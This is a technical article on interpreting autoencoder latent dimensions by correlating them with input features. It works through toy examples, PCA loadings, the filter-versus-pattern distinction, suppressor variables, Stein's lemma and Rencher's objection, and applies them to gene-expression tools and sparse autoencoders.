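# Interpreting the latent dimensions of nonlinear autoencoders by their correlation with input features

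## How latent dimensions are matched to input features by correlation

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each data point into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the data point from that list. Biologists use autoencoders to summarise the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Psychologists have tried them on personality questionnaires, and AI researchers apply a variant to the internal signals of language models. The lists are useful for grouping and plotting samples, but the numbers in them are not labelled. A cancer researcher may have 64 numbers per tumour without knowing whether the third one tracks cell division, immune activity or the machine that processed the sample.

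Analysts often use correlation to name the latent dimensions. They take one of the 64 dimensions, compute its correlation with every measured gene across all the tumours, and interpret it by the genes that correlate most strongly. This takes a few lines of code and works on any network. Part of its appeal comes from principal component analysis, an older technique in which the same calculation gives nearly the same answer as looking inside the model. In a nonlinear autoencoder, the two answers can diverge.

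### The parts of an autoencoder

Let $x$ be one sample, a vector of $p$ input features. An input feature is one measured variable, such as the expression level of a gene (roughly, how much of its RNA the sample contains) or the answer to a questionnaire item. The encoder is a function $f$ that turns the sample into a code $z = f(x)$ with $d$ entries, the latent dimensions. The decoder is a function $g$ that turns the code into an approximation of the sample, $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Training adjusts both functions to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ averaged over the samples.

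In single-cell gene expression work, which Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) review in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, $p$ can reach tens of thousands, while $d$ is often about 50. The code is therefore a bottleneck. The network cannot copy the sample through it unchanged, so to reconstruct the sample well it has to use regularities in the data, such as genes that rise and fall together.

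The encoder and decoder are usually stacks of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes it through an activation function. A popular choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without activation functions, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear map and could not represent relationships that hold only under a condition. *Interpretable generative deep learning* (Treppner, Binder and Hess, 2022) gives the example of three genes, two of which function only when the third is active. One latent dimension in a nonlinear network can track the level of the first two given that the third is on, which no weighted sum of the three levels can do.

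For each sample, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean and a standard deviation per latent dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The training loss adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence term, which penalises codes whose distribution differs from a chosen one, usually independent standard Gaussians. This term lets a user generate new samples by drawing codes at random, and it pushes the latent dimensions towards independence. Because the codes are drawn at random, a sample has no fixed latent values to correlate with input features. Huang and Zhang (2022), in *Exploring Factor Structures Using Variational Autoencoder in Personality Research*, use the means instead.

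Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reverse the proportions. They have far more latent dimensions than inputs, and a penalty in the loss keeps most of them at zero for any given sample. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form for language models, where $x$ is a vector of a model's internal activations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

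Here $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, the $W$s are weight matrices and the $b$s are constant offsets. In the SAE literature, "feature" means a latent dimension, whereas in statistics it means a measured input.

### Why there are no weights to inspect

A deep nonlinear autoencoder has no single number that links gene $j$ to latent dimension $k$, even though it has many weights. A first layer of 500 neurons over 16,736 genes would already hold more than eight million.

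With only one layer between input and code, a single weight links each input feature to each latent dimension. Each latent dimension is $z_k = \sigma(\sum_j W_{kj}x_j + b_k)$, so row $k$ of the matrix $W$ lists its weights. Fan (2017), in *Autoencoder Node Saliency*, trained a network of this kind on handwritten digits and drew the weights of single latent dimensions as images. The dimension that best separated 0 from 1 had a patch of slightly negative weights in the middle, where a 1 has ink and a 0 has none. The image for the harder pair of 4 and 9 showed no such obvious region, so even weights that can be read directly may not mean much to a human.

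Put one hidden layer in between and the encoder becomes $z = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$. The effect of a small change in feature $j$ on latent dimension $k$ is then

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_j} = \sum_h (W_2)_{kh}\;\sigma'(a_h)\;(W_1)_{hj},$$

where $h$ runs over the hidden neurons and $a_h$ is the weighted sum arriving at neuron $h$. If the activation function were linear with slope 1, the middle factor would be 1 everywhere and the sum would be one entry of the product $W_2W_1$, which is a perfectly good table. With ReLU the middle factor is 1 for the neurons that are active on this sample and 0 for the others. Different samples switch on different neurons, and each pattern of active neurons has its own table. In the three-gene example, the first gene has no influence on the latent dimension in samples where the third gene is silent, and a positive influence elsewhere. Any single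 entry would be wrong for some of the samples.

Treppner and colleagues sort the remedies into those that change the model so that it has interpretable parts and those that leave the model unchanged and describe it from outside. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, took the first approach. They kept a nonlinear encoder but replaced the decoder network with a single matrix, so that every gene has a weight on every latent dimension. On 125,775 cells from mouse embryos, one dimension was associated with the genes *Pou5f1* and *Tdgf1*, both important for an early embryonic tissue called the epiblast. Their model had a higher reconstruction error than an ordinary VAE on the same data. The matrix also describes only the decoder, so it shows how predicted expression changes with the code but not which genes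 determined the code.

Correlation belongs to the second group. It needs nothing from the network except the codes.

### Where the habit comes from

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Component $k$ assigns feature $j$ a weight $v_{jk}$, and a sample's score on the component is $z_k = \sum_j v_{jk}(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$. The same weights, used in the other direction, rebuild the sample from its scores. PCA is thus an autoencoder with a linear encoder and a linear decoder. (The reverse needs a qualification. A linear autoencoder fitted to squared error recovers the same space as PCA, as Fan notes, but its weight vectors need not be perpendicular, and no variances come attached to them.)

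The link between a weight and a correlation takes three lines to derive. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the features. The weight vector $v_k$ is an eigenvector of $S$, meaning $Sv_k = \lambda_k v_k$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the scores. The covariance between feature $j$ and the scores is entry $j$ of $Sv_k$, which is $\lambda_k v_{jk}$. Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\sigma_j$ for the feature and $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ for the scores, gives

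$$\operatorname{corr}(x_j, z_k) = \frac{v_{jk}\sqrt{\lambda_k}}{\sigma_j}.$$

If the analyst has standardised the features, every $\sigma_j$ is 1, and the correlations within one component are the weights times a constant, so both rank the features identically. *Pomegranate seed clustering by machine vision* reports both for nine image measurements. On the first component, circularity has a weight of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.95, roundness has 0.41 and 0.78, and area has −0.28 and −0.53. The ratio of correlation to weight is about 1.9 for all nine features, apart from rounding. On the second component it is about 1.5, so similar weights on different components do not imply similar correlations.

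Weights and correlations agree less closely when the features are not standardised. In *It's a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)*, Settanni and Srai (2025) prove the formula and complain that users mistake weights for correlations. Their small example has two features with very different variances, whose weights on the first component are 0.94 and 0.34 in absolute size. The formula converts these to correlations of about 1.00 and 0.89, so the second feature is nearly as good a marker of the component as the first despite its much smaller weight.

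Much of the confusion comes from the word "loading", which some authors use for the weight and others for the correlation. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, distinguish weights, which build the component out of the features, from loadings, which express how strongly each feature is associated with the component. The two are numerically equal in ordinary PCA under the usual scaling, but not in sparse PCA, which forces some of the coefficients to zero. In their toy matrix of five observations and three variables, the first component equals half the first variable, so it can be computed exactly from that variable alone. The second variable is unnecessary for the calculation but still correlates with the component at about 0.71. This example is entirely linear, so nonlinearity is not the cause of the difference between weights and loadings,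 though it makes the difference harder to see.

Researchers who moved from PCA or factor analysis to autoencoders kept using loading tables. Linear analyses already used correlations to identify named groups of variables. For example, *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* derives the formula above and uses it to find sets of metabolites associated with a component. An autoencoder has no $v_{jk}$, but researchers can still compute the correlation on the left-hand side of the formula.

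### The scoring procedure

*LaCoGSEA* (Zheng and Bryson, 2026), short for "latent correlation GSEA", is a tool for gene expression data that uses a clear, recent version of the method.

1. Train the autoencoder, then encode every sample. Each latent dimension becomes a column of numbers, one per sample.
2. For each gene and each latent dimension, compute the Pearson correlation coefficient across the samples.
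3. Arrange the coefficients in a matrix with one row per gene and one column per latent dimension.
4. Sort each column from the most positive coefficient to the most negative, keeping the sign.
5. Name the dimension from the result.

In step 5, Zheng and Bryson pass the whole sorted list to gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which tests whether the genes of a known pathway cluster near one end of the list. Many analysts would instead read off only the top few features. Their largest dataset has 7,429 breast cancer samples and 16,736 genes. With the 64 latent dimensions they chose, step 3 yields a little over a million coefficients.

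They include step 2 because linear models have explicit loading matrices, while nonlinear autoencoders need a measure of association, computed afterwards, to relate the latent dimensions to genes. They also want long lists of genes that act together, since pathways consist of many co-regulated genes, and they argue that attribution methods built to explain predictions favor a few dominant genes. Both reasons are sound, though limited. Their third reason is weaker. They argue that Pearson correlation becomes "mathematically appropriate" once the encoder has unfolded the tangled structure of the data. But their training loss contains only the reconstruction error and penalties on the size of the network's parameters, and neither requires a linear relation between a gene and a latent dimension. The decoder is also nonlinear, though a single matrix would be enough if every gene were a linear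 function of the latent dimensions.

A small example with five samples and three genes (A, B and C) shows the calculation. The encoder's weights are set by hand to give two latent dimensions, $z_1 = \max(0, A - 2)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, 4 - C)$.

| Sample | A | B | C | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
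| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

To correlate gene B with $z_1$, we first subtract each column's mean (3 for B, 1.2 for $z_1$). The products of the paired deviations sum to 7.0, and the squared deviations sum to 10 for B and 6.8 for $z_1$. The correlation coefficient is therefore $7.0/\sqrt{10 \times 6.8} = 0.85$. The same calculation gives the other five cells of the matrix.

| Gene | Correlation with $z_1$ | Correlation with $z_2$ |
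|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.12 | −0.97 |

An analyst who saw only this matrix would call $z_1$ the "A and B" dimension and $z_2$ an inverse measure of C. Only the name for $z_2$ matches the encoder's formula, because the formula for $z_1$ does not include B. B has a correlation of 0.85 with $z_1$ because it has a correlation of 0.80 with A.

### Three questions behind one score

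Whether "A and B" is a mistake depends on which of three questions the analyst was using the association score to answer.

- **What does the encoder read?** If feature $j$ changed in a sample and everything else stayed the same, would latent dimension $k$ change?
- **What does the decoder write?** If latent dimension $k$ changed and the rest of the code stayed the same, which rebuilt features would change, and by how much?
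- **What varies together in the data?** Across the samples at hand, which features tend to be high when latent dimension $k$ is high?

The toy network needs a decoder before it can answer the second question. Suppose the decoder is linear and has the weights that minimise the squared reconstruction error for the five codes above. For $z_1$ the three answers are:

| Gene | Change in $z_1$ when the gene rises by 1 | Change in the rebuilt gene when $z_1$ rises by 1 | Correlation with $z_1$ |
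|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in samples 3 to 5 and in sample 2, 0 in sample 1 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| B | 0 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The encoder does not use B, yet the decoder changes B almost as much as A, because samples with a high $z_1$ in these data usually have a high B. The decoder's figure for C is larger than expected from the correlation because it measures the effect of changing $z_1$ with $z_2$ held constant, while the correlation also reflects changes in $z_2$ that accompany changes in $z_1$. The effect of A on the code is not constant, and in sample 1 raising A by one unit does not change the code.

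A Pearson coefficient is direct evidence on the third question, at least for linear relationships. It is indirect evidence on the first two, and its quality depends on the network and on how the features are related to each other. In practice, a laboratory that wants a cheap test for $z_1$ needs to measure A, because measuring B would mislead it in a patient group where the two genes no longer vary together. For a biologist who wants to know which gene programme is active when $z_1$ is high, however, B is useful information. The pathway analysis in LaCoGSEA serves the biologist's purpose, which is the best argument for using correlations there.

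Reading and writing also differ in trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Each latent dimension has one encoder vector and one decoder vector with the same number of entries, so the two can be compared directly. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries would have a cosine similarity near 0, so 0.8 means considerable agreement, but not enough to use one vector in place of the other.

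*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) shows the encoder weights of a standard SAE trained on images of digits, and they look like noise. According to the paper, the encoder only has to produce values that the decoder can invert, so the recognisable structure ends up in the decoder. It would have been hard to name the latent dimensions from the encoder weights alone.

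The values used in the correlation can also change what it measures. Huang and Zhang correlated each latent mean with the questionnaire items as rebuilt by the decoder, reasoning that reconstruction removes noise. The decoder rebuilds each item from the code alone, so these correlations reflect what the decoder does with the codes and how the codes vary together, but leave out everything in the original answers that the network failed to capture. Huang and Zhang called the correlations loadings, as in factor analysis, and used them to match factors from separate training runs. Because loadings assume a linear relationship, they interpreted the factors by a different method, setting one factor at a time to zero and checking which items the decoder then rebuilt less accurately.

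## Theory: what the correlation measures and what it leaves out

With a linear encoder, a short calculation shows exactly what the association score measures. Suppose that one latent dimension is a weighted sum of the features, $z = w^\top x$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = \operatorname{Cov}(x, x)\,w = \Sigma w.$$

For feature $j$, this covariance is $\Sigma_{jj}w_j + \sum_{i \neq j}\Sigma_{ji}w_i$. The first term is the feature's own weight times its variance. The sum adds the weight of every other feature, multiplied by that feature's covariance with $j$. A gene can therefore have a high score because the encoder uses it, because the encoder uses genes that rise and fall with it, or both. The two contributions can also cancel. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation but does not separate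 them. Each score depends on that feature's weight alone only when the features are uncorrelated, and genes in tissue samples are usually correlated.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met this problem when they trained classifiers to tell mental states apart and then drew the classifiers' weights as maps of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that such maps can point to the wrong places. They call the weight vector $w$ a filter, because it extracts a quantity from the measurements. The pattern is a different vector, $a$, which describes how the extracted quantity appears in the measurements. If all variables have mean zero, it satisfies

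$$x = a z + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon, z) = 0.$$

Taking the covariance of both sides with $z$ gives $\Sigma w = a \operatorname{Var}(z)$, so $a = \Sigma w / \operatorname{Var}(z)$. A least-squares regression of each feature on $z$ gives the same coefficients, so the pattern $a$ is the best linear decoder that uses only $z$.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Take three independent quantities with variance 1: a signal $s$, such as the rate of cell division in a tumour, a disturbance $d$ from the way the laboratory processed the sample, and random noise $e$. The three measured features are

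$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_3 = s + e.$$

The encoder computes $z = x_1 - x_2$. The disturbance cancels and $z$ equals $s$. The covariances follow from the formula:

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $x_1$ and $x_3$ have variance 2 and $z$ has variance 1, their correlations with $z$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71.

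| Feature | Filter (encoder weight) | Pattern (best decoder weight) | Correlation with $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Feature $x_2$ is a suppressor. It has no relation to the quantity that the encoder computes, but the encoder needs it to remove noise from $x_1$. Suppressors are common in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading, even though age alone would not predict the disease.

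The correlations fail to identify the suppressor, $x_2$, and are high for $x_3$, which the encoder ignores. This matters to anyone who wants to compute $z$ from fewer measurements. In a linear regression, the two features with the highest correlations, $x_1$ and $x_3$, explain at most two thirds of the variance of $z$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ explain all of it. However, the correlations correctly describe what a decoder should output for every feature when it receives $z$.

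The filter also has a drawback, since it depends on the noise. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that a weight vector must be perpendicular to the disturbance to cancel it, so the disturbance largely determines its direction. In the example, $d$ adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the features, and the dot product of this vector with the filter is zero. If $x_2$ were $2d$ instead of $d$, the filter would have to change to $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$, even though the signal had not changed. The pattern would stay at $(1, 0, 1)$.

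A suppressor can even have the largest weight in a model. In a two-channel example that Haufe and colleagues constructed, only the first channel's average differs between two mental states. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the state, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the state. Forcing the weights to be sparse does not solve the problem, because a sparse filter can extract a quantity that appears in many channels. In the three-feature example, the filter gives $x_3$ a weight of zero, although half of the variance of $x_3$ is signal.

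They also compared filters and patterns on a five-minute EEG (electrical activity recorded from 59 electrodes on the scalp) of a resting person. They extracted the five components with the clearest alpha rhythm and, for each filter and each pattern, looked for a single source in the brain that could produce it. The best sources matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56. EEG is a favourable case because electrical signals add up linearly on their way to the scalp, which gives the pattern a physical meaning, whereas no comparable law connects a latent dimension with the expression of a gene.

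A pattern describes the latent dimension that the network computes, which may differ from the quantity the analyst has in mind. Suppose the encoder removes only half of the disturbance and computes $z = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 = s + \tfrac{1}{2}d$. The correlation of $x_2$ with $z$ correctly rises from 0 to 0.45, because $z$ now contains some of the disturbance. But an analyst who believed $z$ measured cell division would mistake $x_2$ for a cell division gene.

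Features can also be ranked by their covariance with $z$ instead of their correlation. If the disturbance in $x_1$ had a variance of 9 instead of 1, the covariance of $x_1$ with $z$ would remain 1, because the signal would enter $x_1$ as strongly as before, but the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.32. Ranking genes by correlation means ranking them by the share of their variance that $z$ explains, so a gene that responds to $z$ and to many other things ranks lower. For this reason Haufe and colleagues generally prefer the covariance, except when the data contain large artefacts that happen to correlate weakly with the signal, because the size of the artefacts would then dominate the covariances. For standardised features the two rankings are the same.

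A linear autoencoder with one latent dimension, trained on squared error, would not learn a filter like $(1, -1, 0)$. It would learn the first principal component, whose weights for these features are 0.74, 0.33 and 0.59. The eigenvector equation makes a principal component's pattern equal to its filter, so the two cannot be confused. Suppressors become possible when the code has more dimensions. A code with entries $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2$ and $x_3 - x_1 + x_2$ recovers $s$, $d$ and $e$ and reconstructs the data without error. Its first entry is the latent dimension from the example.

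### When latent dimensions correlate with each other

For a code with several latent dimensions, the general formula of Haufe and colleagues is

$$A = \Sigma W \Sigma_z^{-1}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a filter, each column of $A$ is a pattern, and $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the latent dimensions. The product $\Sigma W$ contains the covariances between features and latent dimensions. The factor $\Sigma_z^{-1}$, which a table of association scores leaves out, corrects for correlations among the latent dimensions. *Adaptive neural network classifier for decoding MEG signals* (2018) uses the same formula for magnetic recordings of brain activity. Multiplying the filters by the data covariance $\Sigma$ is enough if the latent components are independent; otherwise the result must also be multiplied by $\Sigma_z^{-1}$.

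The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose we add a second latent dimension to the example, so that $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_3$. The correlation between $x_3$ and $z_1$ is still 0.71, because neither variable has changed. But the best decoder now copies $x_3$ from $z_2$ and gives $z_1$ a weight of zero when reconstructing $x_3$, so the correlation column for $z_1$ no longer describes how the decoder uses $z_1$.

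The opposite error also occurs. Suppose the code is $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$. The best linear decoder reconstructs $x_3$ as $z_1 - z_2$, because this difference equals $s$. So $z_2$ has a decoder weight of −1 for $x_3$, although their correlation is 0. Here the suppressor is a latent dimension, and it acts in the decoder.

This second case limits Haufe and colleagues' general rule that the parameters of a forward model are interpretable and those of a backward model are not. A decoder is a forward model because it runs from hidden quantities to measurements, and an encoder is a backward model. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) is more cautious about both directions, because a weight reflects what a predictor contributes in the context of the rest of the model, and a predictor can have a large weight without containing any information about the response. Interpreting the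 decoder's weights instead of the encoder's would therefore not remove the problem when latent dimensions are correlated.

### Nonlinear encoders

A nonlinear encoder has no fixed filter, but it has a gradient $\nabla f(x)$, the vector of changes in the latent dimension per unit change in each feature at one particular sample. If the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the average gradient takes the place of the filter. This is a consequence of Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. *Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) gives a version for two jointly Gaussian vectors $X$ and $X'$ and a function $h$ that is differentiable almost everywhere, with partial derivatives of finite average size:

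$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, h(X')) = \operatorname{Cov}(X, X')\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla h(X')].$$

With the input $x$ for both vectors and the encoder function $f$ of one latent dimension for $h$, the formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = \Sigma\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)].$$

In one dimension, the standard Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(x) = -x\varphi(x)$, so integration by parts turns the average of $x f(x)$ into the average of $f'(x)$.

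If the encoder in the example has a ReLU, so that $z = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and $s$, $d$ and $e$ are Gaussian, the gradient is $(1, -1, 0)$ in the half of the samples where $s$ is positive and zero in the rest. Its average is therefore $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$. The covariances are half of what they were, and the correlations are 0.61, 0 and 0.61. These correlations are lower than for the linear encoder, but they rank the features in the same order and lead to the same two errors about which features the encoder uses.

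Because the formula contains $\Sigma$, multiplying the covariances by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the average gradient. A linear regression of $z$ on all features at once does this. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, study responses whose mean is an unknown function of one weighted sum, which includes any encoder with a single layer. They prove that with Gaussian inputs the regression recovers the direction of the weights, as long as the function and the weighted sum have a nonzero covariance. Every non-constant monotone function, such as a ReLU, meets this condition. In the example, the regression returns a multiple of $(1, -1, 0)$, which includes the suppressor.

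This simple method for finding out which features the encoder uses needs more samples than gene expression studies usually have. Even LaCoGSEA's largest dataset has more than twice as many genes as samples. With more features than samples, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the latent dimension equally well. A penalty on the size of the weights would select one of them, but the choice would depend partly on the penalty.

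The formula can also fail when the features are not Gaussian. Suppose a single feature $x$ has an exponential distribution shifted to mean zero, which is skewed, and the encoder computes $z = x^2$. The gradient is $2x$, which averages to zero, so the formula gives a correlation of zero, but the actual correlation is 0.71. Analysts often take logarithms of gene expression levels to reduce their skew, but this does not make the levels of thousands of genes jointly Gaussian.

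Even with perfectly Gaussian data, an average can hide a great deal. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the features $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The model computes

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

Its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$, which is nonzero at almost every sample but averages to zero. Correlations over the whole dataset would be zero for all three features. (A zero correlation despite strong dependence is a larger subject, which the next section covers.)

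Their method, PatternLocal, computes a pattern around one sample. It approximates the model near the sample by a linear function with weights $w$, then regresses the features of nearby samples on that function's output. For the suppressor $x_3$, the covariance with the output is $\sigma_d^2(w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of $d$. Substituting the gradient for $w$ makes the sum in parentheses $s_2 - s_1 + s_1 - s_2 = 0$. In their simulation of 2,500 samples, PatternLocal's score for $x_3$ was almost zero, while three standard attribution methods gave it substantial importance.

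The derivation is only approximate because it uses the covariances of the entire dataset for the samples near one point. Giving more weight to nearby samples changes those covariances, so the terms cancel completely only when the neighbourhood is wide. The method also needs enough samples in each neighbourhood, and Gjølbye and colleagues first reduce the number of features to make that feasible. The calculation does not require the output to be a prediction, so an analyst could use a latent dimension instead.

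### Nonlinear decoders

Stein's lemma also connects the association score with the decoder. Write each feature as the decoder's output plus a residual, $x_j = g_j(z) + r_j$, where $z$ is now the whole code. If the latent dimensions are jointly Gaussian and the residuals are uncorrelated with them,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z, x_j) = \Sigma_z\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla g_j(z)].$$

If the latent dimensions are also independent of each other, $\Sigma_z$ is diagonal and the score for feature $j$ and latent dimension $k$ is

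$$\operatorname{corr}(x_j, z_k) = \frac{\sigma_{z_k}}{\sigma_{x_j}}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial z_k}\right].$$

The right side averages the decoder's slope, which is the change in the rebuilt feature per unit change in the latent dimension. For standardised features, the other terms on the right are the same for every feature within one latent dimension, so sorting that dimension's correlations ranks the features by average decoder slope. This is the best theoretical case for naming latent dimensions by correlation, because it equates a score computed without the decoder with a property of the decoder.

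A plain autoencoder does not have to satisfy these conditions. The condition on residuals is the least worrying, because a decoder with the lowest possible squared error predicts the average of each feature given the code, which leaves residuals uncorrelated with the latent dimensions. But a reconstruction loss contains no term that would make the latent dimensions Gaussian or independent. An encoder that ends in a ReLU produces many exact zeros, and a sparse autoencoder's latent dimensions are zero for most samples, so their distributions are far from Gaussian. Two latent dimensions can also be strongly correlated without increasing the reconstruction error. A latent dimension's correlation with a feature can then differ from the decoder's weight, as in the example with $z_2 = x_3$. LaCoGSEA's training loss does not prevent this, so its correlations have no guaranteed relation to what its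 decoder outputs.

Variational autoencoders come closer to these conditions because the Kullback–Leibler term in their loss pushes the codes toward independent Gaussians, though the match is only approximate because the loss also includes reconstruction error. Analysts usually correlate the features with the latent means instead of the random draws that the decoder receives. This doesn't change how the features rank within a latent dimension. The added noise averages to zero for every sample, so the covariance with a feature is the same for the mean and the draw, and the two correlations differ only by a factor that is constant within the dimension. An analyst can also check the conditions directly by plotting the distribution of each latent dimension and computing the correlations between dimensions, which takes less effort than the scoring.

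### Rencher's objection

Statisticians debated such correlations long before autoencoders became popular. In *On the Use of Correlations to Interpret Canonical Functions*, Rencher (1988) considered two types of weighted sums of variables. Canonical discriminant functions separate groups of observations as well as possible. Canonical variates are pairs of sums, one from each of two sets of variables, with the highest possible correlation. Many users interpreted these sums by correlating them with the original variables. Rencher objected that the correlations "merely reproduce univariate statistic values" and are useless for judging what a variable adds to the others.

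For two groups the proof is one line. The discriminant function has the weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the group means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ to get the covariances removes the inverse and leaves

$$\Sigma w = \mu_1 - \mu_2.$$

The within-group correlation of feature $j$ with the function is thus proportional to the difference between the feature's group means divided by its standard deviation. A separate t-test on each feature ranks the features in the same order. The analyst fits a model to all the variables jointly but then interprets it with numbers that were available before the fit.

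Haufe and colleagues derive the same result for least-squares regression on a known target. They accept that the fitted model adds nothing to the interpretation in that case, and they do not regard this as a defect. In their example, a surgeon has to know which brain tissue takes part in a function, so the relevant quantity is a region's own relation to that function. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, follows the same approach with canonical variates. It treats the coefficients as filters, warns that a channel with a high coefficient need not resemble the variate, and interprets the patterns instead.

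Rencher (1992) gave the opposite advice in *Interpretation of Canonical Discriminant Functions, Canonical Variates, and Principal Components*, recommending the standardised coefficients as the source of information about the joint contribution of the variables. The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about what the user wants to know. Rencher's question is close to "What does the encoder read?", but it also takes into account that a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. Haufe and colleagues ask what varies together with the extracted quantity. With only one latent dimension, their answer also covers what the best linear decoder would write.

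The part of Rencher's objection about reproducing known statistics does not apply directly to an autoencoder, because it requires a target that exists before the model, as group labels do before anyone fits a discriminant function. A latent dimension exists only after training, so no test on single genes could have produced its correlations in advance. The same is true of principal components. Haufe and colleagues make this point about unsupervised methods in general, where nobody can correlate the measurements with the hidden quantity until a model has estimated it.

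The objection still partly applies when a latent dimension closely follows a known variable. If a latent dimension learned from tumour data separates two cancer subtypes almost perfectly, the genes that correlate with it will be nearly the same as those found by simply comparing the subtypes. The list then confirms what the dimension represents but adds no new finding about the genes. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid the extreme version of this problem by regressing the features on the model's output rather than on the true label. They note that regressing on the label would produce an explanation of the task instead of the model.

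The part about context applies fully here. Once the network has produced the codes, each score is computed from only one feature and one latent dimension. If the example had a fourth feature, $x_4 = s$, one encoder might compute $x_1 - x_2$ and another might copy $x_4$. Their codes would be identical for every sample, so both would have correlations of 0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1 with the four features. No analysis of these numbers could tell the two encoders apart, but they would behave differently if a laboratory measured $x_4$ badly.

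### What score a suppressor should get

The modern version of the dispute concerns attribution methods, which score how much each input feature matters to a model's output. Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that such a score is useful for most purposes only if the method has the statistical association property, meaning that it gives a feature a nonzero score only if the feature and the target are statistically dependent. They list eleven popular methods that lack this property, including the gradient, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one sample), and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features).

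Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for several of these failures in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Their model has one informative feature, one suppressor and correlated noise. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.8, the best classifier gives the suppressor a slightly larger weight than the informative feature. Permutation importance measures how much the error grows when one feature's values are shuffled across samples. It is about 0.51 for the suppressor and 1.91 for the informative feature, whereas the suppressor's value in the pattern is exactly zero.

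An autoencoder has no external target, but the latent dimension can serve as one. Correlation then has the statistical association property automatically, because a nonzero correlation implies statistical dependence. This is only a weak reason to use correlation, since even a poor measure of association has the property. A feature with a score of zero can still be related to the latent dimension, because the property only constrains nonzero scores.

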